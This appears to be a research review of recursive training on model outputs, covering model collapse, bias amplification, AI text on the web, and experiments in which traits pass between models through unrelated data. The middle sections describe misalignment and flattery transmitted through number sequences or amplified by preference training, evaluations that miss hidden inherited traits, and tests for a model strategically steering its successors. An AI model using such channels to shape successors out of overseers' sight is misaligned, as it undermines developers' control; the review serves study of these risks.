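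A hypothetical example shows why a biased checker can help at first and then stop helping. Suppose the true value is 0 but the checker treats c as correct. Each round of filtering moves the average of the synthetic data a tenth of the way from the model's current estimate to c, and that average becomes the next model's estimate. If the first model's estimate is 5c, the error shrinks to about 1.1c after 35 generations but never falls below c. If the first model had no error, its successors would move from 0 toward c.

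Adding real data reduces this bias but does not remove it. The estimate settles at 0.47c if 10 percent of each training set is real and at 0.09c if half is real.

A model can also filter its own training data. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering outputs by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse even with no real data after the start. The result includes conditions for language models. But self-checking adds no outside information, so it cannot correct an error the model is confident about. It would probably have kept the wrong answer about Spanish motives in Keisha and colleagues' experiment. It may also skew the data, since in the CIFAR-10 experiment that rewarded confidence, the selected pictures became clearer but the classes became less balanced.

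### Who sets the direction

In most of these loops, whoever controls the choice of training data or the reference data has more lasting influence than the earlier models. The exception is a loop without reference data in which users come to like what they see, because an early model can then change the preferences that later decide which outputs are used for training.

| Design | What sets the direction | What earlier outputs can still decide |
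|---|---|---|
| Users with fixed preferences | The users' rewards | Which options are available, and the proportions of equally liked ones |
| An owner and the public | Both sets of rewards, with weights that depend on the procedure | The proportions among the survivors |
| Several models that share data | All the selectors, and how much each model takes from the others | Little, if enough real data produce a single stable point |
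| Changing preferences, no reference data | The initial mix of outputs and preferences | Which output takes over |
| Changing preferences, enough reference data | The supplier of the reference data, together with the rule by which users choose | Nothing in the long run |
| Correction or checking | The checker's beliefs and blind spots | Whatever the checker does not test |

People and filters can select only from the outputs a model produces. Suppose users would prefer B to A, but an earlier model produces B once in 10,000 outputs. If the next training set consists of 1,000 outputs, each picked from a separate group of four, there is a 67 percent chance that B appears in none of the 4,000 candidates. In that case, if each training set replaces the last, a model that learns its data perfectly would never produce B again, even though users prefer it.

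## Experiments that plant a trait and follow it through later models

An earlier model can also influence later ones through the content of its outputs, no matter who selects them. Researchers measure this influence by giving a model a distinctive trait, training a chain of later models on its outputs, and checking how much of the trait survives. Other studies follow a political or gender bias that the model already has.

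Finding the trait in a late model is not enough to show steering, because drift, the training procedure or the base model could produce the same result. Four tests help to separate these explanations:

- Lineages that differ only in their random seeds move in the same direction, whereas drift would scatter them.
- The lineages differ from one that went through the same training without a planted trait.
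- The end point depends on the earlier outputs, and not only on the base model or the selector.
- For strategic steering, the earlier model chose its outputs for their effect on its successors.

Comparing seeds takes more than a few lineages. If a trait were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, it would rise in all of three lineages one time in eight, and in all of ten about one time in a thousand.

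### How a trait passes in one round

The experiments build on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to prefer a particular animal or tree and then had it write number sequences. They discarded any output that broke the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When the original model was instructed to prefer owls, the fine-tuned copies chose the owl in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning.

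The controls rule out some simpler explanations. The shift did not appear when the numbers came from a teacher without an instructed preference or from teachers that preferred other animals. Cloud and colleagues trained five students in each condition.

Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code also makes it give hostile or dangerous answers in unrelated conversations. Student models that learned only from this model's number sequences gave such answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as control models.

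Transmission depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights or having base models that behave very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because they share starting weights, but other mismatched pairs did not reliably transmit the trait. Putting the number sequences in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not transmit it either, so the sequences don't seem to encode owls in a way that any model could detect.

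A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why the starting weights matter. The argument is simplest for a student that minimizes squared error. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some dataset respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs on that dataset then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original parameters and takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

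Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Unless it is exactly zero, the student moves toward the teacher, even if the data have nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The theorem covers one very small step and gives no estimate of how much of a trait passes in a full round of training.

The effect also occurs in ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls. When the original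 sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points, so a filter that checks only meaning would probably miss this kind of transmission. However, the reported confidence intervals reflect variation among test questions, not among repeated training runs.

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested simple traits and that the mechanism remains unclear.

### Ten generations of a harmless preference

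Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed such a trait for ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer owls, and used each copy to start a lineage. Each copy wrote number sequences. The researchers filtered out anything that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the rest. That model then wrote the data for the next one. Only the first model in each lineage was trained on text about owls.

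The researchers asked each model to choose an animal and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also compared activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. For each later model, they took the first models of the other lineages, found the direction in which owl training had moved their activations, and measured how far that later model's activations had moved in the same direction.

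| Measure | First model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Shift in activations, relative to the first model | 1 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.58 |

The unmodified model mentioned no owls in 300 answers, so the tenth models still mentioned them far more often than normal. The three lineages gave similar results, with owls in 11, 12 and 15 of 60 answers.

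Most of the decline came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The decline then slowed. Between generations 1 and 5, each model's rate of owl answers averaged 86 percent of its predecessor's, and between generations 5 and 10 it averaged 93 percent. If the rate kept falling by 7 percent per generation, it would be about 10 percent by generation 20. Vo and colleagues write that ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate will slowly fall to zero or level off above it.

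A model could also have the trait without showing it in its answers. All the later models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Without the prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, yet their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. An evaluation under a single set of conditions could therefore miss an inherited trait. The activation measure would not easily solve this problem, because building it requires access to the first models.

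These figures come from favourable cases. The researchers chose two of their three lineages because much of the data survived the filter. Among eight first models that differed only in random seed, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. In a further lineage, the first model answered mostly in words, so the filter left very little training data and the trait did not pass on. A control lineage with no planted trait showed essentially no shift in activations, but it ran for only two generations.

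Every generation in every lineage started from the same base model and was trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method, and Vo and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in that paper's experiments when all the weights were trained. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether this explanation covers the results with GPT-4.1. But the explanation does make the ten-generation result a poor guide to what would happen if a developer trained a whole model from scratch.

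### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits that appear openly in a model's outputs and tested whether the traits would grow. They were a mystical style called "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for people, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and a misaligned tendency to give risky financial advice. The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

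| Training | What the next model learns from | Where each round starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The latest model's answers to requests for advice | The initial model | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Document training | Documents written freely by the latest model | The initial model | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers in which the latest model's answer always beats the initial model's | The previous model | Frequent growth |
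| Preference training with restarts | The same kind of pairs | The initial model | Mostly no growth |

For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 on the strength of the trait and on coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as growth if, in the fourth round or later, the trait score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the planted trait.

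The researchers call repeated fine-tuning "mostly idempotent", where an idempotent operation is one that has no further effect when repeated. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 rounds of supervised fine-tuning without growing.

Whether a trait grew under supervised fine-tuning was very sensitive to the amount of data. When the researchers planted superstitious optimism with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 outputs per round, the trait grew. With 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Document training was also sensitive to the amount of data. The clearest cases of growth used 30 documents per round, and with 50 the same traits held steady or faded.

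The researchers then used new random seeds to repeat supervised fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the same model with the planted trait, but in only 1 of 170 when they also planted the trait again with a new seed. Growth is less fragile than the second figure implies, because planting a trait with so few examples was unreliable. For hopelessness, 14 examples brought the model to the 5 percent threshold for the trait, and 16 brought it to the 40 percent threshold. Many replanted models therefore never acquired the trait, so fine-tuning could not amplify it. Even with the same starting model, growth varied widely by trait, from none of 20 repeats for superstitious optimism to 20 of 30 for hopelessness.

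As a trait grew stronger, the model's answers usually became less coherent. The superstitious model scored nearly the maximum for its trait, but its answers were mostly lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural barrier to a trait's growth. The barrier is weaker for flattery, as their most flattering models stayed fluent on the surface while praising dangerous plans, such as stopping medication.

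### Why repeated preference training amplifies a trait

The preference experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The latest model's answers were always labeled as preferred, so training reinforced whatever distinguished that model from the initial one. The preferences therefore changed as the model changed, whereas they are fixed in the theory of curated loops.

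When the weights carried over, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, contempt for people grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. Coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Trait scores in the early rounds were close to the initial model's, so a planted difference could grow large even if it was at first too small to show up in the scores.

A simplified calculation shows why carrying the weights over matters. Suppose every answer either shows the trait or does not, and let D be the latest model's log odds of showing it minus the initial model's. With unlimited pairs and perfect training, DPO adds D/β to the log odds of the model at the start of the round, where β is a setting that limits how far training can move a model. Real training achieves less, so call the amount added s × D. The next model's difference from the initial model is

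(1 + s) × D

if the weights carry over, and

s × D

if the round starts again from the initial model. With s = 0.5, six rounds multiply D by about 11 in the first design and leave less than 2 percent of it in the second.

Restarting helps only if s is small. If s is greater than 1, the trait grows even with restarts. Under perfect training, s would be 1/β, which is 10 at one of the settings Roe and colleagues used. Their restarted runs mostly stayed flat, so each round must have moved the models much less than perfect training would. They found growth in only one restarted setup, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and its scores stopped rising after the second round. They sensibly advise limiting the number of preference rounds that build on one another, but a provider that trains harder in each round could still see growth after a restart.

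Carrying the weights over was not enough to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues found no growth when they ran document training without restarts. In supervised fine-tuning for hopelessness, the trait grew in some runs and not in others, whether or not the weights carried over. A model trained by imitation has little left to learn once it matches its training data, but Roe and colleagues' preference training has no such stopping point as long as the latest model still differs from the initial one.

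### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that political bias grew across successive models without preference training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained each later model on its predecessor's continuations of passages from these articles, and used a classifier to judge the political leaning of the generated text.

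Before fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8 percent of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7 percent after training on the balanced articles and peaked at 67.6 percent in generation 6 before levelling off. Adding a random tenth of the real articles in each round brought the share down to 41.9 percent by generation 10, and accumulating all the data gave 42.7 percent.

Deterministic text generation is a likely cause of the rise. Wang and colleagues used it to make the experiment easier to reproduce, but it can strengthen a small majority, as in the 60/40 example. They also do not say whether each round restarted from the original GPT-2, so weights carried over from earlier rounds may have contributed.

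They propose another explanation, in which the training steps that reduce a model's error also happen to increase its bias. They support this with a simulation that uses bell-shaped distributions between 0 and 1. Each generation after the first gives more weight to data points that had a higher probability under the previous model. With large samples, this effectively squares the previous model's probabilities, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. The simulation shows that a model trained this way would amplify a bias, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 learns this way.

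Wang and colleagues also argue that the bias grows through a different mechanism from model collapse. They linked weight changes in 3,243 of 9,216 neurons to bias and in 1,033 to text quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap supports their view, although correlations cannot show which neurons caused the changes in bias or text quality.

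In another run, all the original articles came from centrist outlets. The share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent, and keeping a tenth of the real articles did not prevent the rise. Wang and colleagues take this result as evidence that real data may not stop a bias from growing. But a model that copied these articles perfectly would produce almost entirely centre-leaning text, so the rise brought the output closer to the real data.

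Measuring political leaning also became harder as the text deteriorated. One tenth-generation article mostly repeated the words "the president", yet the classifier gave it a 58 percent chance of being right-leaning. The 66 fine-tuned models come from one run of eleven models in each of six conditions, so the results do not show how much repeated runs would vary.

### Gender bias in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether retraining a model widens the gap in how accurately it identifies men's and women's occupations. They trained all the weights of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 biographies from 28 professions. For each test biography, the model chose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They measured the gap as the root mean square, across professions, of the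 difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies.

In some lineages, each synthetic biography began with up to 30 tokens of a real one, which left about half of the text synthetic. In others, the model saw three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one. The table gives the gaps in percentage points:

| Training text | Starting weights | After human text | After round 1 | Highest | After round 5 |
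|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued biographies | Carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued biographies | Restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies | Carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| New biographies | Restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The researchers also trained a model repeatedly on only the human biographies. Its gap stayed between 11 and 13 points after the first round, so repeated training by itself does not explain the increases. With continued biographies and restarts, almost all of the increase came in the first synthetic round. The gap then fluctuated with little overall change, much as most traits held steady in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

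Some professions moved further in a stereotyped direction. When the weights carried over and the model continued real biographies, it recognized female nurses better than male ones, and the gap grew from 9 to 43 points. But the root mean square of the gaps also rises when individual gaps swing in either direction. In the restarted version of the same experiment, the successive gaps for nurses were 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs with new seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the overall increase is a consistent shift.

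A smaller gap doesn't always mean a fairer model. In the lineage whose gap fell back to 13.5, the model also became worse at answering questions in general, and its accuracy on MMLU dropped from 42 to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

### Why the bias studies find growth

The studies begin with different kinds of traits. In Roe and colleagues' restarted loops, a planted trait has to survive an imperfect copy in every round, and restarting from the initial model pulls the next model back toward the initial model's normal behaviour. A bias already in the base model returns at every restart. Convergence to the learner's bias would predict that such a bias grows.

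The measures also differ. Wang and colleagues' right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points from generation 0 to its peak, just below the 15-point threshold that Roe and colleagues used for growth. The scales are not directly comparable, but a lower threshold makes growth easier to find. The studies also used different sampling and restart rules, and the bias studies did not repeat their runs, so it is hard to separate these explanations further.

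### Applying the tests for steering

The table compares the experiments on the tests that do not involve strategy:

| Study | Same direction across seeds | Difference from an untreated lineage | End point depends on earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, one round | Yes, with five runs per condition | Yes | Yes, after one round |
| Gisler and colleagues, one round | Not tested | Yes, for some animals | Yes, after one round |
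| Vo and colleagues, ten generations | Yes, in three lineages, two of them chosen for high data yield | Yes, but the control ran for two generations | Yes at generation 10, but the effect may fade |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Growth rarely repeated | No planned control | Some traits persisted, while growth was unreliable |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training with carried-over weights | Growth across many settings, but no reported repeats with new seeds | No planned control | Probably, since different planted traits grew under the same rule |
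| Wang and colleagues | One run per condition | No planted trait to compare | Unclear |
| Proskurina and colleagues | No reported repeats | Yes, compared with human text alone | Not tested |

The models from Roe and colleagues' failed attempts to replant hopelessness serve as an accidental control. They went through the same loop without acquiring the trait, and their scores stayed low. This suggests that the loop did not create hopelessness by itself, though a planned control for every trait would be more convincing.

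Wang and colleagues found that the balanced and centrist starting articles led to different end points. But the original articles also supplied the prompts in every round, so the difference cannot be attributed to the earlier models' outputs alone.

None of these experiments tests strategic steering, because the researchers chose the traits and decided which models would train on the outputs. Gisler and colleagues even told the teacher models to express their love of the animal in their answers, but this instruction was about style and did not mention a later student model.

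The wording of an output is also weak evidence of strategy. A model that Roe and colleagues had trained on bliss examples wrote a mystical document with a request that readers share it so that other AIs would awaken. Imitation is enough to explain this apparent attempt to spread, because the model had learned from similar mystical writing. To test for strategy, an experimenter would have to vary what a model is told about the later use of its outputs while keeping the task the same. The model would have to write differently when told that a successor would learn from the text, and that difference would have to move the successor toward a target the earlier model favoured.

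## Evidence from the web and from deployed models

In the trait experiments, researchers decided which outputs each new model trained on, but on the open web no one controls the whole cycle of models producing text and later models training on it. Researchers can estimate how much online text comes from AI models and compare models released in different years, but they usually cannot tell which AI-written pages a particular model trained on.

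### How much of the web is AI text

The best estimates from 2026 use two public archives. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which let them look at pages when they first appeared.

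| Study | Pages sampled | Detector | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% of pages in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 24% of pages in August 2026, corrected for detector errors |
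| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages from 33 monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |

The 35 percent covers only new pages, while the other two figures also include pages from before chatbots existed. When the Pew sample from the July 2026 crawl is restricted to pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share showing signs of AI authorship is 35 percent. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and these are not a random subset, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology.

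The gap between 10 and 24 percent is harder to explain. It widens when the comparison covers only English, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 32.8 percent. Both teams used the same open detector, which flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. On test collections that were not part of its training data, it caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting Pew's result for both kinds of error gives

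(10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1) = 12.6 percent

so missed AI text accounts for little of the difference. The choice of pages and the detector settings may account for more. Visokay and colleagues scored only the main text of pages with at least 500 characters, and their settings flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests a lower threshold than Pew's.

Pew also compared the open detector with a commercial version on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96 percent of them. But because most pages are human-written, two unrelated detectors with the same flag rates would agree on about 90 percent.

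Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors and chose Pangram v3, which made no errors on passages longer than 50 words. But they tested only 20 AI-written and 20 human passages in each length range, and a detector with an error rate as high as 14 percent could make no errors on 20 passages. In a much larger test, Visokay and colleagues ran a later version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as AI-written. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 35 percent, although the two versions may have different error rates.

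Detectors are much weaker outside English. In a multilingual test collection, the open detector caught only 36 percent of the AI texts, which came from 2023 models. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 17 percent for non-English pages therefore depends on a large correction and limited test data.

AI text is also unevenly spread across domains. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. In the least-linked 90 percent of domains, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the most-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The rate was 29.5 percent on .com domains and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov domains.

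### Why a share of pages is not a share of training tokens

A 2026 crawl includes old pages as well as new ones, so the 35 percent figure for new pages is a poor estimate of how much AI text is in a model's training data. Even the share among all pages can be a poor estimate, because pages differ in length and developers filter them. A page also counts as AI text if a person wrote it and a model only edited it.

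For example, suppose 24 of every 100 web pages contain AI text and are half as long as the rest. These pages supply 14 percent of the web tokens. If a filter keeps a quarter of their text and half of everything else, their share falls to 7 percent. If the filtered web text makes up 60 percent of the training set and the remainder is human text, the AI pages supply about 4 percent of the whole set. If they were instead twice as long as the others and twice as likely to pass the filter, they would supply 56 percent of the filtered web tokens.

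These calculations cover only synthetic text that developers scrape by accident. Some developers, such as the makers of the Trinity models, also add synthetic data on purpose, and some training sets may contain more of this than of the scraped kind.

### Whether the web resembles accumulation

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement experiments represent the web poorly, because people don't delete existing web data after training a model. They expect synthetic data to accumulate alongside real data while training sets grow and improve. Meta, for instance, trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They therefore give more weight to the accumulation experiments, in which test loss stayed stable, and predict that average loss on real data will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

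They are less optimistic about the tail, and expect models to stop learning some rare real data, though they do not know how much or how soon. To their knowledge, nobody had linked the accumulation of data to definitions of collapse other than average loss. The argument for accumulation is therefore strongest for average loss, the measure least sensitive to rare cases.

Their estimate of how long collapse takes has a similar limit. In the simple resampling model, the expected number of generations before only one distinct item remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy, a measure of the original variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But under replacement, many of the rarest words would vanish in the first round, and a biased sampler can change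 common outputs much faster than drift does.

The web could also differ from the accumulation setting in ways that give less protection against collapse. The usual error bound assumes that every generation adds the same amount of synthetic data, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some guarantees fail if production accelerates. In the earlier example of a persistent offset b, ten rounds of equal-sized additions shift the average by about 2b. If each addition instead doubles the whole dataset, every round shifts the average by b/2, which adds up to 5b after ten rounds. After 100 rounds, the total shift is about 4.2b with equal-sized additions and 50b with doubling.

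The web is far from doubling in this way. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. They also cite counts by the company Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of all pages can rise even when the AI share of new pages stays level, because older human-written pages make up less of the total each year.

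Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading developers have already collected text from before the chatbot era. That text preserves old rare cases, but it cannot supply rare facts about later events or new ways of speaking. Developers need recent text for those, and a smaller share of recent text is written by people.

Filters that remove AI text also remove human text they mistake for it, and most of these mistakes may involve unusual writing. Visokay and colleagues' open detector flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual pages from before 2022, over six times its rate for English-only pages. Nearly all of these flags were false alarms, perhaps because the detector reacted to website templates. Discarding every flagged page would remove more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages.

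Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, had similar trouble with a tool that scores whole collections of text for signs of AI writing, such as narrow vocabulary and missing rare phrases. They tested it on legal, clinical and source-code text because people naturally write these repetitively. A simple threshold flagged human text four times as often as intended, so they had to recalibrate it for each field. They also warn against removing more text than the AI share warrants.

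Finally, most of the experiments follow a single lineage of models, whereas the web contains text from many developers' models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that this diversity helps, but Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether degradation persists in a varied mix of models. Mixing would help if the models made independent errors. With ten equally common models, the variance of the average error would then be a tenth of one model's. A bias shared by all ten would not shrink, so it matters whether different developers' models produce similar text.

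### Diversity in dated web pages and successive models

Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). AI pages were on average 33 percent more similar to one another than human pages were. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either the rate of false claims or the similarity of writing styles.

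Both results call for caution. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It measured style narrowly, by shared sequences of three characters. Anything else that changed steadily over those months, such as the mix of topics, would also correlate with the rise of AI text. The study describes text that later models might be trained on, but it does not test those models.

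*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered 100 open-ended questions from real users. The researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured the distance between models that different providers released around the same time.

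For the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the user questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time. A few unusual models are therefore unlikely to have caused the result. However, the repeats used the same prompts, and there were only ten objects.

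Distances between whole answers can also reflect length and layout. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), one model looked exceptionally original mainly because of its wordiness and formatting. To avoid this, Parikh asked 105 models for single words in 96 categories, eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked simply to pick a word. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that had human data.

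The models' most common answer in a category was usually not the answer that occurs most often in ordinary text. On average, the leading answer made up 63 percent of the total in each category, compared with the 12 percent expected if the models had picked answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text.

Parikh found no overall trend across releases after accounting for whether a model was a small, fast version or a flagship. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the shared answers over time, but Claude models moved closer and then reversed direction. Gemini's typical answer became about twice as likely to match other models' answers. If scraped outputs were the main cause, you might expect models trained on data from the same web to move together, though differences in later training could hide a common trend.

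In three openly documented training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning on example answers brought models closer to the shared answers than any other stage did. This suggests that much of the similarity arises after training on web text. It does not rule out influence between models, because the fine-tuning examples may come from other models.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of scraped outputs. Patel and colleagues say they cannot account for distillation, shared training data or common training methods. Neither study tests whether models retain rare facts. A model that always answers "oak" may be able to describe hundreds of other trees, much as the image models could reconstruct faces with glasses that they no longer generated.

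### What rising benchmark scores leave out

Benchmark scores kept rising through 2026, which is good evidence against a general breakdown. If model outputs scraped from the web had damaged released models as badly as replacing the original training data with model outputs damaged small ones, later models should have become worse at ordinary tasks, but they improved.

The web has not been a severe test of model collapse, though. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that only about 11 percent of pages contained AI text in January 2025, and many current models probably learned from crawls with a lower AI share than today's. A rising score also does not show how well the same model would have done without AI text, so the results do not rule out that AI text slowed improvement.

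Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence about the tail. Suppose 1 percent of a benchmark's questions concern rare facts. If accuracy on these falls from 60 to 30 percent while accuracy on the rest rises from 80 to 90 percent, the overall score rises from 79.8 to 89.4 percent. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that collapse in language is likely to be subtle and hard to detect, and a benchmark that averages over common questions could easily miss it.

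Several other changes in the same years could hide the effect of scraped outputs, or look like it:

| Change | How it could hide damage | How it could look like damage |
|---|---|---|
| More compute and larger models | Skills improve even if the data get worse | Parikh cites evidence that larger models in a family are often less varied |
| Filtering | It removes the worst AI pages | It also discards unusual human text |
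| Synthetic data made on purpose | It can teach skills that scraped pages cover poorly | It passes on another model's habits directly |
| Post-training, the stages after a model learns from its main text collection | It raises scores on many tasks | It concentrates answers on a few favourites |

These effects can cancel out, so scraped text may be harmful even when no decline is visible. A loss of variety is not proof of harm. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no drop in accuracy that they could attribute to AI text, but they did not produce that text through repeated training.

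### What a decisive study would need

To isolate the effect, researchers would need to know where each document came from. AI-text detectors make too many errors for this, especially in languages other than English. Archived pages from before 2022 are a fairly safe source of human text. For later pages, records from publishers and AI providers would be more reliable than detectors, particularly if they showed which model wrote a page and whether a person revised it.

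Comparing a model trained on a 2021 crawl with one trained on a 2026 crawl would not be enough, since the later crawl also covers new events and different websites. Researchers would have to match the human and AI documents by topic, date, language and length, then train otherwise identical models from scratch on different combinations:

| Training set | Human text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 100 units | None |
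| Same total size | 76 units | 24 units |
| All human text kept | 100 units | 32 units |

The last two sets have the same share of AI text. If only the model with 76 units of human text lost rare facts, the likely cause would be the missing human text, and adding AI pages would not be harmful in itself. If both models lost them, the AI text would be the more likely cause. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, and the researchers would have to test the models both before and after post-training.

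Researchers would also have to choose the rare cases in advance, for example facts that appear in one, ten or a hundred human documents. To detect a fall in accuracy from 50 to 45 percent, a standard comparison needs about 1,600 questions for each model. If only 1 percent of a general benchmark's questions covered rare facts, it would need 160,000 questions to include that many. Direct questions would show which facts a model can recall when asked, but researchers would also need to count which rare cases appear in text it writes freely, since that text could enter the next training set.
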